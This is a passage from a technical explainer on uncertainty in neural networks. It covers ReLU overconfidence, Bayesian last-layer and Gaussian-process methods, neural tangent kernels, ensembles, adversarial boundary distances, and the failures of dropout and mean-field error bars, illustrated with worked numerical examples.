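In the Gaussian example, confidence rightly increases with distance, because an input far out on one side is much more likely to come from that side's class. But this assumes that the input came from one of the two clouds. If it might have come from elsewhere, high confidence far from all the data is unjustified.

Most networks in common use are confident even far from their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLUs, the units that output max(0, z). Each unit is either off, and outputs 0, or on, and passes z through unchanged. Once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear function plus a constant. A network with N units has at most 2^N on-off patterns, so the input space splits into a finite number of regions,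 each with its own function of this kind.

Multiplying an input x by a growing number δ moves it outwards along a straight ray. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one never returns to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one. There, every class's logit is a straight-line function of δ. Unless classes tie for the largest slope, the gap between the logit with that slope and all the others grows without limit, and its class's probability tends to 1. Hein and colleagues require that no two classes have identical weights within a region, which they expect of practically any normally trained network.

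Suppose the gap in the last region is 0.3δ − 1. At δ = 10 the gap is 2 and the confidence is 88%, and at δ = 50 the gap is 14 and the confidence is above 99.9999%. Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method that divides all logits by a constant, can slow this rise but not stop it. If the constant is 10, the confidence at δ = 470 is the same as it was at δ = 50 without scaling.

The theorem needs an unbounded input space. A pixel can't be brighter than white, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, as Hein and colleagues point out. It applies more naturally to inputs such as prices or sensor readings that have no fixed maximum.

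Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that a partial Bayesian treatment puts a ceiling on this confidence when there are two classes. They keep the trained network and treat only its last layer as Bayesian logistic regression, with a Gaussian posterior over that layer's weights. Let the features entering the last layer be δu, where u is a fixed direction and δ grows. If the weights have mean μ and covariance Σ, the logit has mean δ(μ·u) and standard deviation δ√(uᵀΣu). The two grow in proportion, so in MacKay's approximation δ eventually cancels out, and the confidence tends to

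σ( |μ·u| / √(π uᵀΣu / 8) ).

For μ = (2, 0), Σ = I (the identity matrix) and u = (1, 0), this limit is σ(2/0.627) = σ(3.19), or about 0.96. The middle columns of the table show the confidence approaching it. The last column adds a variance of 0.01δ³, which is the basis of a later remedy.

| δ | Best weights only | Gaussian posterior | Posterior plus cubic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% | 84% |
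| 10 | above 99.99% | 96% | 95% |
| 100 | above 99.99% | 96% | 91% |
| 10,000 | above 99.99% | 96% | 58% |

The ceiling arises because every set of weights in this example has a decision boundary through the origin, so an input moving outwards along a ray never crosses any of them. As the input moves out, each set's predicted probability approaches 0 or 1, and the average approaches the posterior share of sets whose prediction approaches 1. This limit is exactly the posterior probability that the first weight is positive, which is 97.7%, so MacKay's approximation is slightly low.

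Whether 96% is low enough depends on the costs. In the earlier cost example, the system acts without asking above 96%. The limit here is 96.05%, so the system would act even on an input ten thousand times farther out than anything it had seen. If an error cost $100,000, it would ask.

More data can also raise the ceiling on confidence. If a hundred times as many examples reduce the variance of the first weight from 1 to 0.01, its mean is 20 standard deviations above zero instead of 2, and the ceiling is practically 100%. But the extra examples may all have come from the same small part of the input space, in which case they don't justify more confidence far outside it.

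In experiments on pairs of similar image classes, Kristiadi and colleagues fed the networks random noise multiplied by 100. Ordinary networks averaged between 98.8% and 100% confidence, and the last-layer method reduced this to between 50.6% and 67.5%. It also lowered confidence on ordinary test images, for example from 99.9% to 79.4% for a pair of handwritten digits. Kristiadi and colleagues had also used random noise to choose the prior variance, so the noise test favors the method. With all ten digits instead of two, a case the theorem doesn't cover, the last-layer method still gave 99.9% confidence on noise multiplied by 2,000. A Gaussian approximation over all the layers reduced that to 55.6%.

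The limit falls to 50% only if the variance grows faster than the square of the distance δ. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) achieves this by adding infinitely many imaginary ReLUs, which switch on one after another as the input moves away from the data. The training data never determined their weights, so each one adds uncertainty. Together they form a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, whose variance grows as δ^3. The mean logit grows as δ and the standard deviation as δ^1.5, so their ratio shrinks as 1/√δ and the confidence tends to 50%, or to 1/C with C classes. The extra variance is negligible near the data and doesn't alter the mean, so engineers can add it to a trained network without losing accuracy. Alexander Meinke and Hein had already reached the same limit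 without a Bayesian network, by estimating how densely the training data cover each part of the input space.

The fall to 50% can be very slow, as the last column of the table shows. Its speed depends on the size of the cubic term, which the theorem doesn't set. Engineers can tune that size on unfamiliar images, but Kristiadi and colleagues found that this slightly worsened calibration on familiar ones. If the unfamiliar images lie close to the training data, no single setting can give high variance to the unfamiliar images and low variance to the training data.

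A 50% probability also isn't necessarily right. If someone shows the tank classifier a tractor, both "Soviet" and "American" are wrong, so the probability of a correct label is zero. An even split triggers a request for help for most ways of weighing errors against such requests, which is usually what we want, but it isn't a calibrated probability of success.

### Many boundaries that fit

The votes in the last example suggest that comparing many possible boundaries is more useful than measuring the distance to one. Suppose there are two clusters of training points on a sheet of paper, with a gap between them. Many straight lines separate the clusters. They all have to pass through the gap, so they are close together there, but they spread apart farther out. If a new point falls between the spread-out lines, some of them place it in one class and the rest place it in the other, so its class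 can be in serious doubt even if the point is far from the line that fits best.

For a linear classifier, the distance from an input to the best boundary is m/‖ŵ‖, where m is the mean logit. At that input, the plausible boundaries scatter around the best one by roughly s/‖ŵ‖, where s is the logit's standard deviation. The ratio of distance to scatter is therefore roughly m/s. If the posterior is Gaussian, the share of plausible boundaries that put the input on the other side is Φ(−m/s), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

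| Photograph | Distance to best boundary | Scatter of boundaries | Share on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny Soviet tank | 3.2 | 1.1 | 0.3% |
| Sunny American tank | 2.5 | 2.1 | 11% |

The sunny American tank is only a fifth closer to the best boundary than the training photographs are, so a warning based on distance alone would probably miss it. But the boundaries scatter almost twice as widely around it, and the share of boundaries that disagree is nearly 40 times as high. This photograph lies between the boundary for the type rule and the boundary for the brightness rule.

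This method is limited by the boundaries in its collection, and the light-only classifier's collection had none that separated the two photographs. A deep network's boundary can take a vast number of shapes, so any practical sample includes only a few of those that fit the data.

### Ambiguous or unfamiliar

Closeness to the decision boundary is a good sign that an input is ambiguous between known classes. The blurred photograph from the earlier example should lie near it. Unfamiliarity depends instead on how far an input is from the training data, so a photograph of a tractor in bright sunshine may be far from the boundary and still be unlike anything the classifier was trained on.

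In *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a score that detects the first kind of doubt very clearly. They train a network to output a vector such as (1, 0) for one class and (0, 1) for the other. An input that could be either tends to get something like (0.5, 0.5), whose length is 0.71 instead of 1, and the score measures that shortfall. On two interlocking crescents of points, a standard test problem, the high scores clustered along the decision boundary. The score was less dependable for unfamiliar images, separating them from familiar ones with an average AUROC of 85%, which rose to 89% when Choi and colleagues added blends of images from different classes to the training data.

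A radial basis function network becomes less confident on inputs far from its training data. Its logits are weighted sums of terms of the form e^(−γd²), where d is the distance from the input to a training example. Far from every example, all these terms approach zero, so the logits become nearly equal. Hein and colleagues give a formula for a distance that guarantees low confidence. For two classes, with γ = 1 and weights that differ by 10 in total, confidence is within five percentage points of 50% once the nearest training example is 2.2 units away. However, the network needs a sensible measure of distance between inputs, and raw pixels don't provide one, because moving a tank slightly to the left changes thousands of pixels.

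Some methods measure distance in the space of a model's outputs. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (Das, Dasgupta and Dutta, 2025) treats a list of class probabilities as a point on a curved surface and measures how far it lies from complete certainty. On 310 validation cases from gene therapy, sending the least certain 34.5% to a person caught 72.5% of the errors. The error rate on the rest was 6.9%, compared with 16.8% for the original classifier. But the distance is 2 arccos(√p), where p is the highest class probability, so it ranks cases by certainty in the same order as p does. It can't detect an unfamiliar input if the network gives one class a high probability.

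### Neighbours and boundary size

Text and DNA have no distance in the usual sense, but we can still test whether small edits change a classifier's answer. Karr and Ruane (2026) did this in *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, using four classifiers that had to identify whether DNA fragments 101 letters long came from an adenovirus, from the virus that causes COVID-19, or from the earlier SARS virus. Each position can hold one of five symbols (four bases and an "unknown" mark), so every fragment has 404 neighbours that differ from it in one position. A fragment is on the boundary if any neighbour gets a different answer. A second measure, Neighbor Similarity, is 1 if all the neighbours get the same answer as the fragment, and falls as fewer do, to 0.84 when 95% match.

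Karr and Ruane trained the classifiers on 5,869 simulated fragments and tested them on 6,000 more. The classifiers got between 74% and 86% of the test fragments right. Karr and Ruane then corrupted the training data by changing each base to a different one with some probability, and retrained the classifiers. Accuracy fell steadily until the probability reached about 0.75, and then collapsed. At a probability of 0.75, each of the four bases is equally likely to appear whatever the original was, so the training fragments contain no information about their source.

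Beyond that point, all four classifiers labelled almost every fragment "adenovirus". They were right about a third of the time, because a third of the test fragments came from that virus. For three of the four, the boundary then began to disappear, since changing one letter of a fragment no longer changed its label. Neighbouring fragments received the same label and the classifiers agreed with one another, but they mislabelled nearly every fragment that did not come from adenovirus.

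Unrelated training data had a similar effect. Karr and Ruane added fragments from other organisms, mostly a bacterium involved in gum disease, to the training set and left the test fragments unchanged. The boundary almost vanished in all three classifiers they retrained, and they warn that Neighbor Similarity would give a false sense of security in this case. Their neural network had only one hidden unit per layer, so its particular failures may not carry over to larger networks. But the problem is general, because a classifier that answers "Soviet" to every photograph has no boundary for an input to be close to.

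The total size of the boundary may be more useful for comparing whole networks. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) estimates it by choosing random points in part of the input space and counting how many lie within a small distance ε of the boundary. The points within ε form a thin layer around the boundary, so their share is roughly proportional to ε times the boundary's area. The paper tests each point with a fast adversarial attack that takes one step along the gradient. If the attack misses a nearby boundary, the count is too low.

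Researchers varied the rate of dropout, a training method that randomly removes units, on three standard image datasets. Among convolutional networks, which suit images, the more accurate ones had smaller decision boundaries. The relationship was less stable in fully connected networks, which don't use an image's layout. A smaller boundary is some evidence of better average accuracy when the type of network fits the task, but its size is one number for the whole network, so it can't identify the images on which the network will fail.

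### Small changes as a test

If distance from the decision boundary tracked reliability, inputs that a network gets right should lie far from it. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured this distance for 100 small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, ten from each class, all labelled correctly by the networks. For each photograph they searched for the shortest change that switched the answer, then the shortest such change at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. They compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, whose training included images altered to fool them. The table gives accuracy after the most damaging change of each length, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

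| Length of change | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 86.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 79.9% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 65.4% |
| 1 | 0% | 36.3% |

A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in one of these images, alters each value by about one brightness level out of 255, which a person wouldn't notice. Yet it is enough to take nearly every photograph across the ordinary network's boundary, and it works in many directions. Even in the tenth direction, a change of this length left the ordinary network only 10.5% accurate. Random directions within the space spanned by the 50 changes also reached the boundary at similar distances.

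Paiton and colleagues also measured the boundary's curvature at points near 50 of the images. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter as well as more distant. The ordinary network's boundary tended to bend away from nearby images. The training method affected both distance and curvature much more than the network's architecture or accuracy did.

Which network in the table is more reliable depends on the event we want to predict. If reliable behaviour means labelling an unaltered photograph correctly, the ordinary network is better, at 95.3% against 90.8%, although its boundary is much closer. If it means giving the right label after any change of length up to 0.25, the adversarially trained network is far better. Distance from the boundary is exactly the right quantity for this second requirement, though an attack can only reveal failures and can't prove that none exist. Distance was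 a poor guide to which network was more accurate on unaltered photographs. The experiment couldn't show whether distance helps to find the errors within one network, because it used only photographs the networks got right.

Distances aren't comparable across tasks either. On handwritten digits, bringing the ordinary network's accuracy below 2% took a change of length 2, eight times the length needed for the photographs.

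High confidence does not protect a network against such changes. Suppose a network assigns 99% probability to the correct answer, which means a logit of 4.6, and the boundary is 0.25 away. The logit must fall to zero over that distance. If it keeps falling at the same rate, another 0.25 takes it to −4.6, and the network assigns 99% probability to the wrong answer. The altered image is then as far from the boundary as the original, so the change can't be detected from either its distance or its probability.

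Averaging over many networks might help if they don't all share the same weak directions. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) argue in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that such weaknesses arise because real data occupy only a thin surface within the space of possible inputs. The training data don't determine how a network's output changes as an input moves off that surface, so one network's output may rise steeply there while another's falls steeply. An attack that follows the gradient exploits one network's slope, but these slopes can cancel in the average over the posterior.

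If the tank classifier had a third feature that was zero in every training photograph, the data would not constrain that feature's weight, which would keep its prior mean of 0 and variance of 4. A single network drawn from the posterior might have a weight of −2 on it. For a sunny Soviet tank, an attacker who sets the feature to 4 lowers that network's logit from 6.4 to −1.6, and the answer becomes "American". In the Bayesian average, the mean logit remains 6.4 while its variance rises from 5.4 to 69.4. The probability of "Soviet" falls from 97% to 77%, so the answer stays the same and the system becomes less sure, as it should. When the feature is zero, the averaged prediction has no slope in the new direction, so an attacker cannot use the gradient there to choose which way to change the feature.

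*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proves a general version for infinitely wide networks, which behave like Gaussian processes. Under assumptions it calls relatively mild, the loss gradient averaged over the posterior vanishes, even if every network drawn from the posterior is vulnerable. Its experiments, like the earlier ones by Carbone and colleagues, used small greyscale images of digits and clothing. In both sets of experiments, the Bayesian networks were highly accurate and resisted attacks that follow gradients. In the 2022 experiments, they also resisted some attacks that don't.

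Real networks are finite, and engineers can average only a limited sample of them from an approximate posterior. If the gradients of n sampled networks point in independent directions, their average is about 1/√n as long as each one, so averaging 100 networks still leaves about a tenth of the gradient. If the approximation gives all the sampled networks similar gradients, much more remains. Even if the average gradient is zero, a search that doesn't rely on gradients may still find a boundary nearby, because the gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of an input.

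Averaging also offers no protection where the training data do determine the slope. In the tank example, the attacker can leave the third feature alone and change the light by the same four units, from 3 to −1. The mean logit falls to −1.3, so the Bayesian average also labels the Soviet tank "American".

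## How can neural network regression be read as Bayesian inference?

Some requirements on an AI model's behaviour are matters of degree. A developer might have people rate several thousand of the model's replies, then train a second network to predict the ratings of new replies. Suppose 0 is an average rating, most ratings fall between −2 and 2, and the network predicts 0.5 for a new reply. The developer also needs an error bar, because the reply is very unlikely to be below average if the prediction is 0.5 ± 0.1, but it could easily be below average if the prediction is 0.5 ± 1.

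The trained network outputs only the 0.5. Bayesian inference can supply the error bar, and ordinary training already does part of the calculation.

### Weight decay as a prior

Engineers often train such a network by minimising its squared error plus weight decay, the penalty on large weights. Let f(x, w) be the network's score for input x with weights w. Assume that each rating yᵢ is the score under the right weights plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and give each weight a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance τ². The negative logarithm of the posterior is then

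Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ, w))² / 2σ² + ‖w‖² / 2τ² + a constant.

Multiplying the expression by 2σ² turns it into squared error plus (σ²/τ²)‖w‖² without moving the minimum. Minimising squared error with weight decay of strength σ²/τ² therefore finds a peak of the posterior. The weight decay should be stronger when the ratings are noisier or the prior is more tightly concentrated around zero.

The location of the posterior's peak doesn't determine its width. Suppose a model has a single weight w and gives the score w·x, with σ² = 0.01 and τ² = 1. One rating of 0.5 at x = 1 puts the peak at w = 0.495, and a hundred ratings at x = 1 that average 0.5 put it at 0.500. The trained models are nearly identical, but the posterior standard deviation is 0.10 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

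### Very wide networks

The full posterior over a network's weights has no exact formula, but it becomes manageable if the network is infinitely wide. Radford Neal showed this in 1994 for networks with one hidden layer. The output of such a network is a sum with one term per hidden unit. If the weights are random and independent, so are the terms, and by the central limit theorem their sum approaches a Gaussian as the number of units grows. The output weights need a variance proportional to 1/N for N units, or the variance of the sum would grow without limit.

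The same argument covers the outputs at any finite set of inputs jointly, so the random network becomes a Gaussian process. Its kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between the outputs at x and x′, describes how similar the two inputs' scores are expected to be. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended the result to deep networks by computing each layer's kernel from the previous layer's.

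A prior over millions of weights thus becomes a prior over functions, and Bayes' rule reduces to matrix algebra. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, k the row of kernel values between the new input x and the training inputs, and y the column of ratings. The posterior for the score at x is Gaussian, with

mean = k (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x, x) − k (K + σ²I)⁻¹ kᵀ.

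Suppose we have one rated reply, at position 0 on a line, with a rating of 0.8 and noise variance 0.01. We use the squared-exponential kernel with length 1, k(x, x′) = e^(−(x − x′)²/2), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 with distance. The variance at distance d is then 1 − e^(−d²)/1.01. If a reply is required to score above average, the mean and variance also give the probability that it will.

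| Distance from the rated reply | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation | Probability that the score is above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.10 | above 99.99% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 73% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

At distance 3 the rated reply has almost no influence, so the prediction returns to the prior. These variances are epistemic. Rating noise adds another 0.01 to the variance of a single new rating.

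In experiments on images of digits and everyday objects, Lee and colleagues treated class labels as numbers to predict. The accuracy of ordinary trained networks approached that of the Gaussian process as the networks were made wider, and the process's variance was strongly correlated with the networks' errors. But the exact calculation is slow for large datasets, because the time to solve the equations grows with the cube of the number of training examples.

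### Surprising labels

The ratings y appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. So for a fixed kernel and noise level, the error bars depend on which replies people rated, not on the ratings they gave.

Suppose people rate two replies, at positions 0 and 0.1, as 0.8 and −0.8. Under the kernel above, the difference between the ratings of two replies this close together has a standard deviation of 0.17, so a difference of 1.6 is more than nine standard deviations. Either the kernel or the noise level must be badly wrong. Yet the predicted score halfway between the replies is 0 with an error bar of 0.07, the same error bar we would get if both ratings were 0.8.

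The conflict shows up in the marginal likelihood, the probability of the ratings under the model's prior. An engineer who adjusts the kernel length and the noise variance to raise the marginal likelihood will get wider error bars in this example. But someone has to run that check, because a surprising label doesn't increase the variance by itself.

### The tangent kernel

Neal's limit describes a network with random weights, and the Bayesian calculation then conditions on the data. Engineers instead start from random weights and train the network by gradient descent on the loss. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) described what this training does in very wide networks in *Neural Tangent Kernel*.

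Let ∇f(x) be the gradient of the output at x, which lists how much that output changes per unit change in each weight. The neural tangent kernel is

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

The kernel measures how much a training step on x′ also changes the output at x. For a linear model such as the two-feature tank classifier, the gradient is the list of features. The kernel between a sunny Soviet tank, (1, 3), and a sunny American one, (−1, 3), is 8, and between the Soviet tank and itself it is 10. A training step on the Soviet tank that raises its logit by 1 therefore raises the American tank's by 0.8.

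In general, the tangent kernel depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that both effects vanish as the hidden layers widen. The kernel approaches a fixed function that depends only on the network's design and the variance of its starting weights, and it stays constant throughout training. With squared error, no weight decay and very small steps, training then has an exact endpoint. If f₀ is the untrained network and X the set of training inputs, the trained network is

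f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)).

The trained network fits every rating exactly, but its output on other inputs still depends on f₀, and therefore on the random start. The members of an ensemble therefore give the same outputs on the training data and different outputs away from it.

### Why a plain ensemble is not a posterior sample

*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) explains why, in the wide limit, the members of an ensemble are generally not draws from a posterior. The spread of the untrained networks follows Neal's kernel, κ, while training follows the neural tangent kernel, Θ. The trained networks' distribution has the form of a posterior only if the two kernels are multiples of each other. They usually aren't, because Θ is κ plus a contribution from all the layers before the last.

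We can calculate the difference for a network with one very wide hidden layer of ReLUs and no constant terms. Suppose there is one noiseless training example, and all inputs have length 1. For two inputs separated by an angle θ in radians,

κ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π and Θ = κ + (π − θ)(cos θ)/π.

The table compares the variance of an infinite ensemble with that of a true posterior whose prior kernel is Θ.

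| Angle from the training input | Ensemble variance | Posterior variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 45° | 0.44 | 1.17 | 0.38 |
| 90° | 0.92 | 1.95 | 0.47 |
| 180° | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

The ratio changes with the angle, so no single rescaling of the ensemble's error bars would reproduce the posterior. The shortfall is largest near the training input.

He and colleagues correct this by adding the missing variance. Before training each network, they draw a second set of random weights, set those for the last layer to zero, and take the dot product of the result with the network's gradient ∇f(x). They add this random function to the network's output and keep it fixed during training, which takes little extra computation. In the wide limit, the networks' outputs before training then have covariance Θ, so each trained network is an exact draw from the posterior.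 He and colleagues also prove that the corrected variance is never lower than a plain ensemble's.

In 2020 they tested the correction on flight delays, training on the first 700,000 records of 2008 and testing on later blocks of the year. Just after the training period, the corrected ensembles performed slightly worse than plain ones because their error bars were wider than they needed to be, but their performance fell less as the data drifted further.

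*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to get the same quantities with less computation. Random network distillation trains a predictor network to imitate a fixed random target network on the training inputs, and uses the predictor's error on a new input as a sign of novelty. Zanger and colleagues proved that in the wide limit, half the squared error equals, on average, the variance of a plain ensemble. A pair of networks with ten outputs each behaves like an ensemble of eleven separate networks. If the target is built from the same kind of random function that He and colleagues add, the errors become exact posterior draws, centred on zero. In small tests with ten training points, the match improved as the networks widened.

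The predictor in random network distillation isn't trained on ratings, so a surprising rating can't change its error. That error is equivalent to the spread of a very wide ensemble trained on squared error, so a surprising rating can't change the spread either.

For classifiers trained on cross-entropy, *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) also finds that the spread among networks trained from different random starts differs from Bayesian uncertainty. Each trained network is the peak of a posterior, but the prior is centred on a different function for each network.

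### Approximations for real networks

Networks of ordinary width learn features, which means that their tangent kernel changes during training. Linearised Laplace deals with this by using the gradients at the trained weights ŵ. It replaces the network with

f(x, w) ≈ f(x, ŵ) + ∇f(x) · (w − ŵ).

This is linear regression on the gradients, so its posterior is exactly Gaussian. The variance of the score is ∇f(x)ᵀA⁻¹∇f(x), where A = I/τ² + Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ/σ². Apart from the noise term, this formula is the one from Bayesian logistic regression with gradients in place of features. The variance also equals that of a Gaussian process whose kernel is τ² times the trained network's tangent kernel. *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes* (2019) develops this link between Gaussian approximations to the posterior and Gaussian processes.

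One could instead draw weights from the same Gaussian and run the original network with them, but this usually works less well. The Gaussian is accurate only near the peak, and the original network no longer fits the data with many of the sampled weights. *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2025) compared the original and linearised networks on 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³, with a gap in the middle. The original network greatly overestimated the uncertainty, while the linearised network's error bars contained the true curve.

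For a large network the matrix A is too big to store, so Wilson and colleagues sample from a similar posterior without it. They add random noise to the trained weights, then train the linearised network until it fits the data again. This training removes the noise in every direction the data determine and leaves the rest. Repeating the process gives an ensemble whose spread matches the tangent-kernel posterior, up to a scale factor the engineer sets using held-out data.

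On a dataset of protein measurements, this took 1.4 seconds once the original network was trained, compared with 1,015 seconds for an ordinary ensemble. Its calibration error was 0.002, compared with 0.011 for the ensemble. On simulated robot-arm data, however, the ensemble assigned higher probability to the true outcomes. *AdaptNTK* (2026) also treats a trained network's tangent kernel as a Gaussian-process covariance. It does this for networks that predict the energies of arrangements of atoms, and uses the variance to choose which arrangements to label next.

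Randomised priors turn an ensemble into a posterior sample when the ratings are noisy. Each network trains on ratings with fresh random noise added, and its weight decay pulls it towards its own random starting weights instead of towards zero. In the one-weight example with a single rating of 0.5, a network that starts at w₀ and trains on the noisy rating y′ ends at (100y′ + w₀)/101. Across the ensemble, w₀ has variance 1 and y′ has variance 0.01, so the final weight has variance (100² × 0.01 + 1)/101² = 1/101, which is the posterior variance. With ordinary weight decay and no added noise, every network would end at 0.495, and the ensemble would show no uncertainty.

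The proof requires a model that is linear in its weights, and wide networks are approximately linear near their initial weights. He et al. add their own correction to randomised priors, because the original method does not account for the difference between the two kernels.

In variational inference, the engineer chooses a simple family of distributions over the weights and searches for the member closest to the posterior. The most common family, called mean-field, gives every weight its own independent Gaussian, so the engineer stores two numbers per weight. In dropout sampling, which is simpler, the engineer runs a trained network many times on the same input, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and uses the spread of the outputs as the error bar. Both methods scale to large networks, but they assume a kind of independence that can badly distort the error bars.

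### Between two clusters

Suppose people have rated many very mild replies and many very severe ones, but none in between. The error bars should be narrow at both clusters and wide in the gap. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves that for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, dropout sampling can't produce this pattern, and mean-field distributions can't produce it along certain lines in input space.

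The proof for dropout is short. The network's output is Σ wᵢ max(0, aᵢ(x)) + b, where aᵢ(x) is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If dropout leaves the inputs alone, each aᵢ is fixed and only the output weights vary. They vary independently, so the variance of the output is

Σ Var(wᵢ) max(0, aᵢ(x))² + Var(b).

Each squared term is zero on one side of a boundary and rises as a parabola on the other, so it is convex. This means that between any two points on its graph, the graph never rises above the straight line joining them. A sum of convex functions is also convex, so the variance between two inputs can't exceed the larger of the variances at those inputs.

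In the mean-field case, the first layer's weights also vary, which adds a second term that need not be convex. Foong and colleagues show that the variance at a point between two inputs is still at most the sum of the variances at those inputs in two cases. In the first, the line joining the inputs passes through the origin, and the point is closer to the origin than either input is. In the second, the line crosses and is perpendicular to a plane where one feature is zero, and the point is closer to that plane than either input is.

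If the standard deviation is 0.10 at each cluster, then in the gap between them it can be at most 0.10 under dropout and 0.14 under mean-field. A Gaussian process with the earlier squared-exponential kernel and one rating at each of −2 and 2 also has a standard deviation of 0.10 at the data, but 0.98 at the midpoint.

The exact posterior can be wide in the gap between clusters of data because its weights are correlated. Where two units are both active, the data may fix only the sum of their contributions, so one weight can be high if the other is low. These variations cancel at the data but not elsewhere. If the weights are independent, their variations can't cancel this way, so uncertainty is low at the data only if each weight has a small variance, which also narrows the error bars in the gap. Foong and colleagues sampled the posterior of such a network with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow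 but accurate method, and found markedly higher uncertainty between the clusters than at them.

With two or more hidden layers, the limit disappears in theory. Foong and colleagues proved that both families can then match any continuous pattern of means and variances as closely as desired. In their experiments, though, variational inference and dropout didn't find such good approximations, and the error bars between the clusters were often about ten times too narrow. Even when they started variational inference from a distribution with the right error bars, further optimisation removed the uncertainty in the gap.

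They also tested the effect on choosing training data, using 11,934 records from a ship's propulsion system. They started each method with five labelled records, then 50 times added the label that the method was most uncertain about. The table gives the error on test records, scaled so that always predicting the average gives an error of about 1.

| Method | Hidden layers | Most uncertain records | Random records |
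|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Dropout sampling | 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Gaussian process | 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 4 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout sampling | 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The shallow mean-field network kept selecting points to label from the outer clusters and not from those near the centre of the data, so it did much worse than choosing points at random. Linearised Laplace keeps the correlations between weights, and *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that it did far better between clusters than mean-field variational inference.

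### Exact inference and unfamiliar inputs

Even exact Bayesian inference doesn't guarantee wide error bars on unfamiliar inputs. In *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) give an example with only two hypotheses, which make different predictions for every input. Once the data have ruled one out, no epistemic uncertainty remains, even for inputs unlike the training data.

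In a Gaussian process, the kernel determines which inputs count as unfamiliar. The squared-exponential kernel works well because its prior variance is the same everywhere, and data reduce that variance by an amount that depends on how close they are. By contrast, Henning and colleagues found that the kernels of infinitely wide ReLU networks have a prior variance that changes from input to input, and that the similarity they assign to two inputs doesn't reflect the distance between them.

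In a one-layer ReLU network without constant terms, doubling an input doubles the output, so one rating at x also largely determines the score at 5x. If x has length 1, the prior variance at x is 1 and the noise variance is 0.01, then the standard deviation at 5x after that rating is 0.50, although 5x is four units from x. An input of length 1 at right angles to x is only 1.4 units from x, but its standard deviation is 0.95. Flagging every input with a standard deviation above 0.6 would therefore flag the nearer input and miss the farther one.

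On a simple two-dimensional dataset, the infinitely wide network's error bars followed the data much less closely than those of the squared-exponential kernel. Henning and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sampled the posteriors of finite networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so treating the network as infinitely wide didn't cause the result. The squared-exponential kernel, like a radial basis function network, still depends on a sensible measure of distance. Two replies that differ by the word "not" can be close together in a computer's representation yet deserve very different ratings.

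### Testing where to trust the error bars

Since the theory can't guarantee good error bars, one can test them separately in each part of the input space. Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues do this for regression with one input and one output in *Identifying Trust Regions of Bayesian Neural Networks*. They train one Bayesian network with an accurate sampling method and another with a faster approximation. Large disagreements between the two suggest a lack of training data, so the researchers divide the input space into regions based on where the size of the disagreement changes. They then compare the predictions with held-out outcomes in each region.

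One of their tests divides each error by its predicted standard deviation, squares the result and averages it over the region. The average should be about 1. A much larger value indicates bias or error bars that are too narrow, and a much smaller one indicates error bars that are too wide. The other test counts how many outcomes fall inside their 95% intervals and doesn't require Gaussian errors.

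Passing such a test is fairly weak evidence. With 200 outcomes and a 1% false-alarm rate, a region passes the counting test if it has 3 to 19 misses, which means its 95% intervals contain between 90.5% and 98.5% of the outcomes.

In one experiment, Walker and colleagues used the curve y = x³ with noise of standard deviation 3. The training inputs ran from −5 to 5 with the middle 30% missing, and the test inputs ran from −6 to 6. Every approximation's predictions failed the tests below −5 and above 5, but mean-field variational inference passed in the central gap, which also had no training data.

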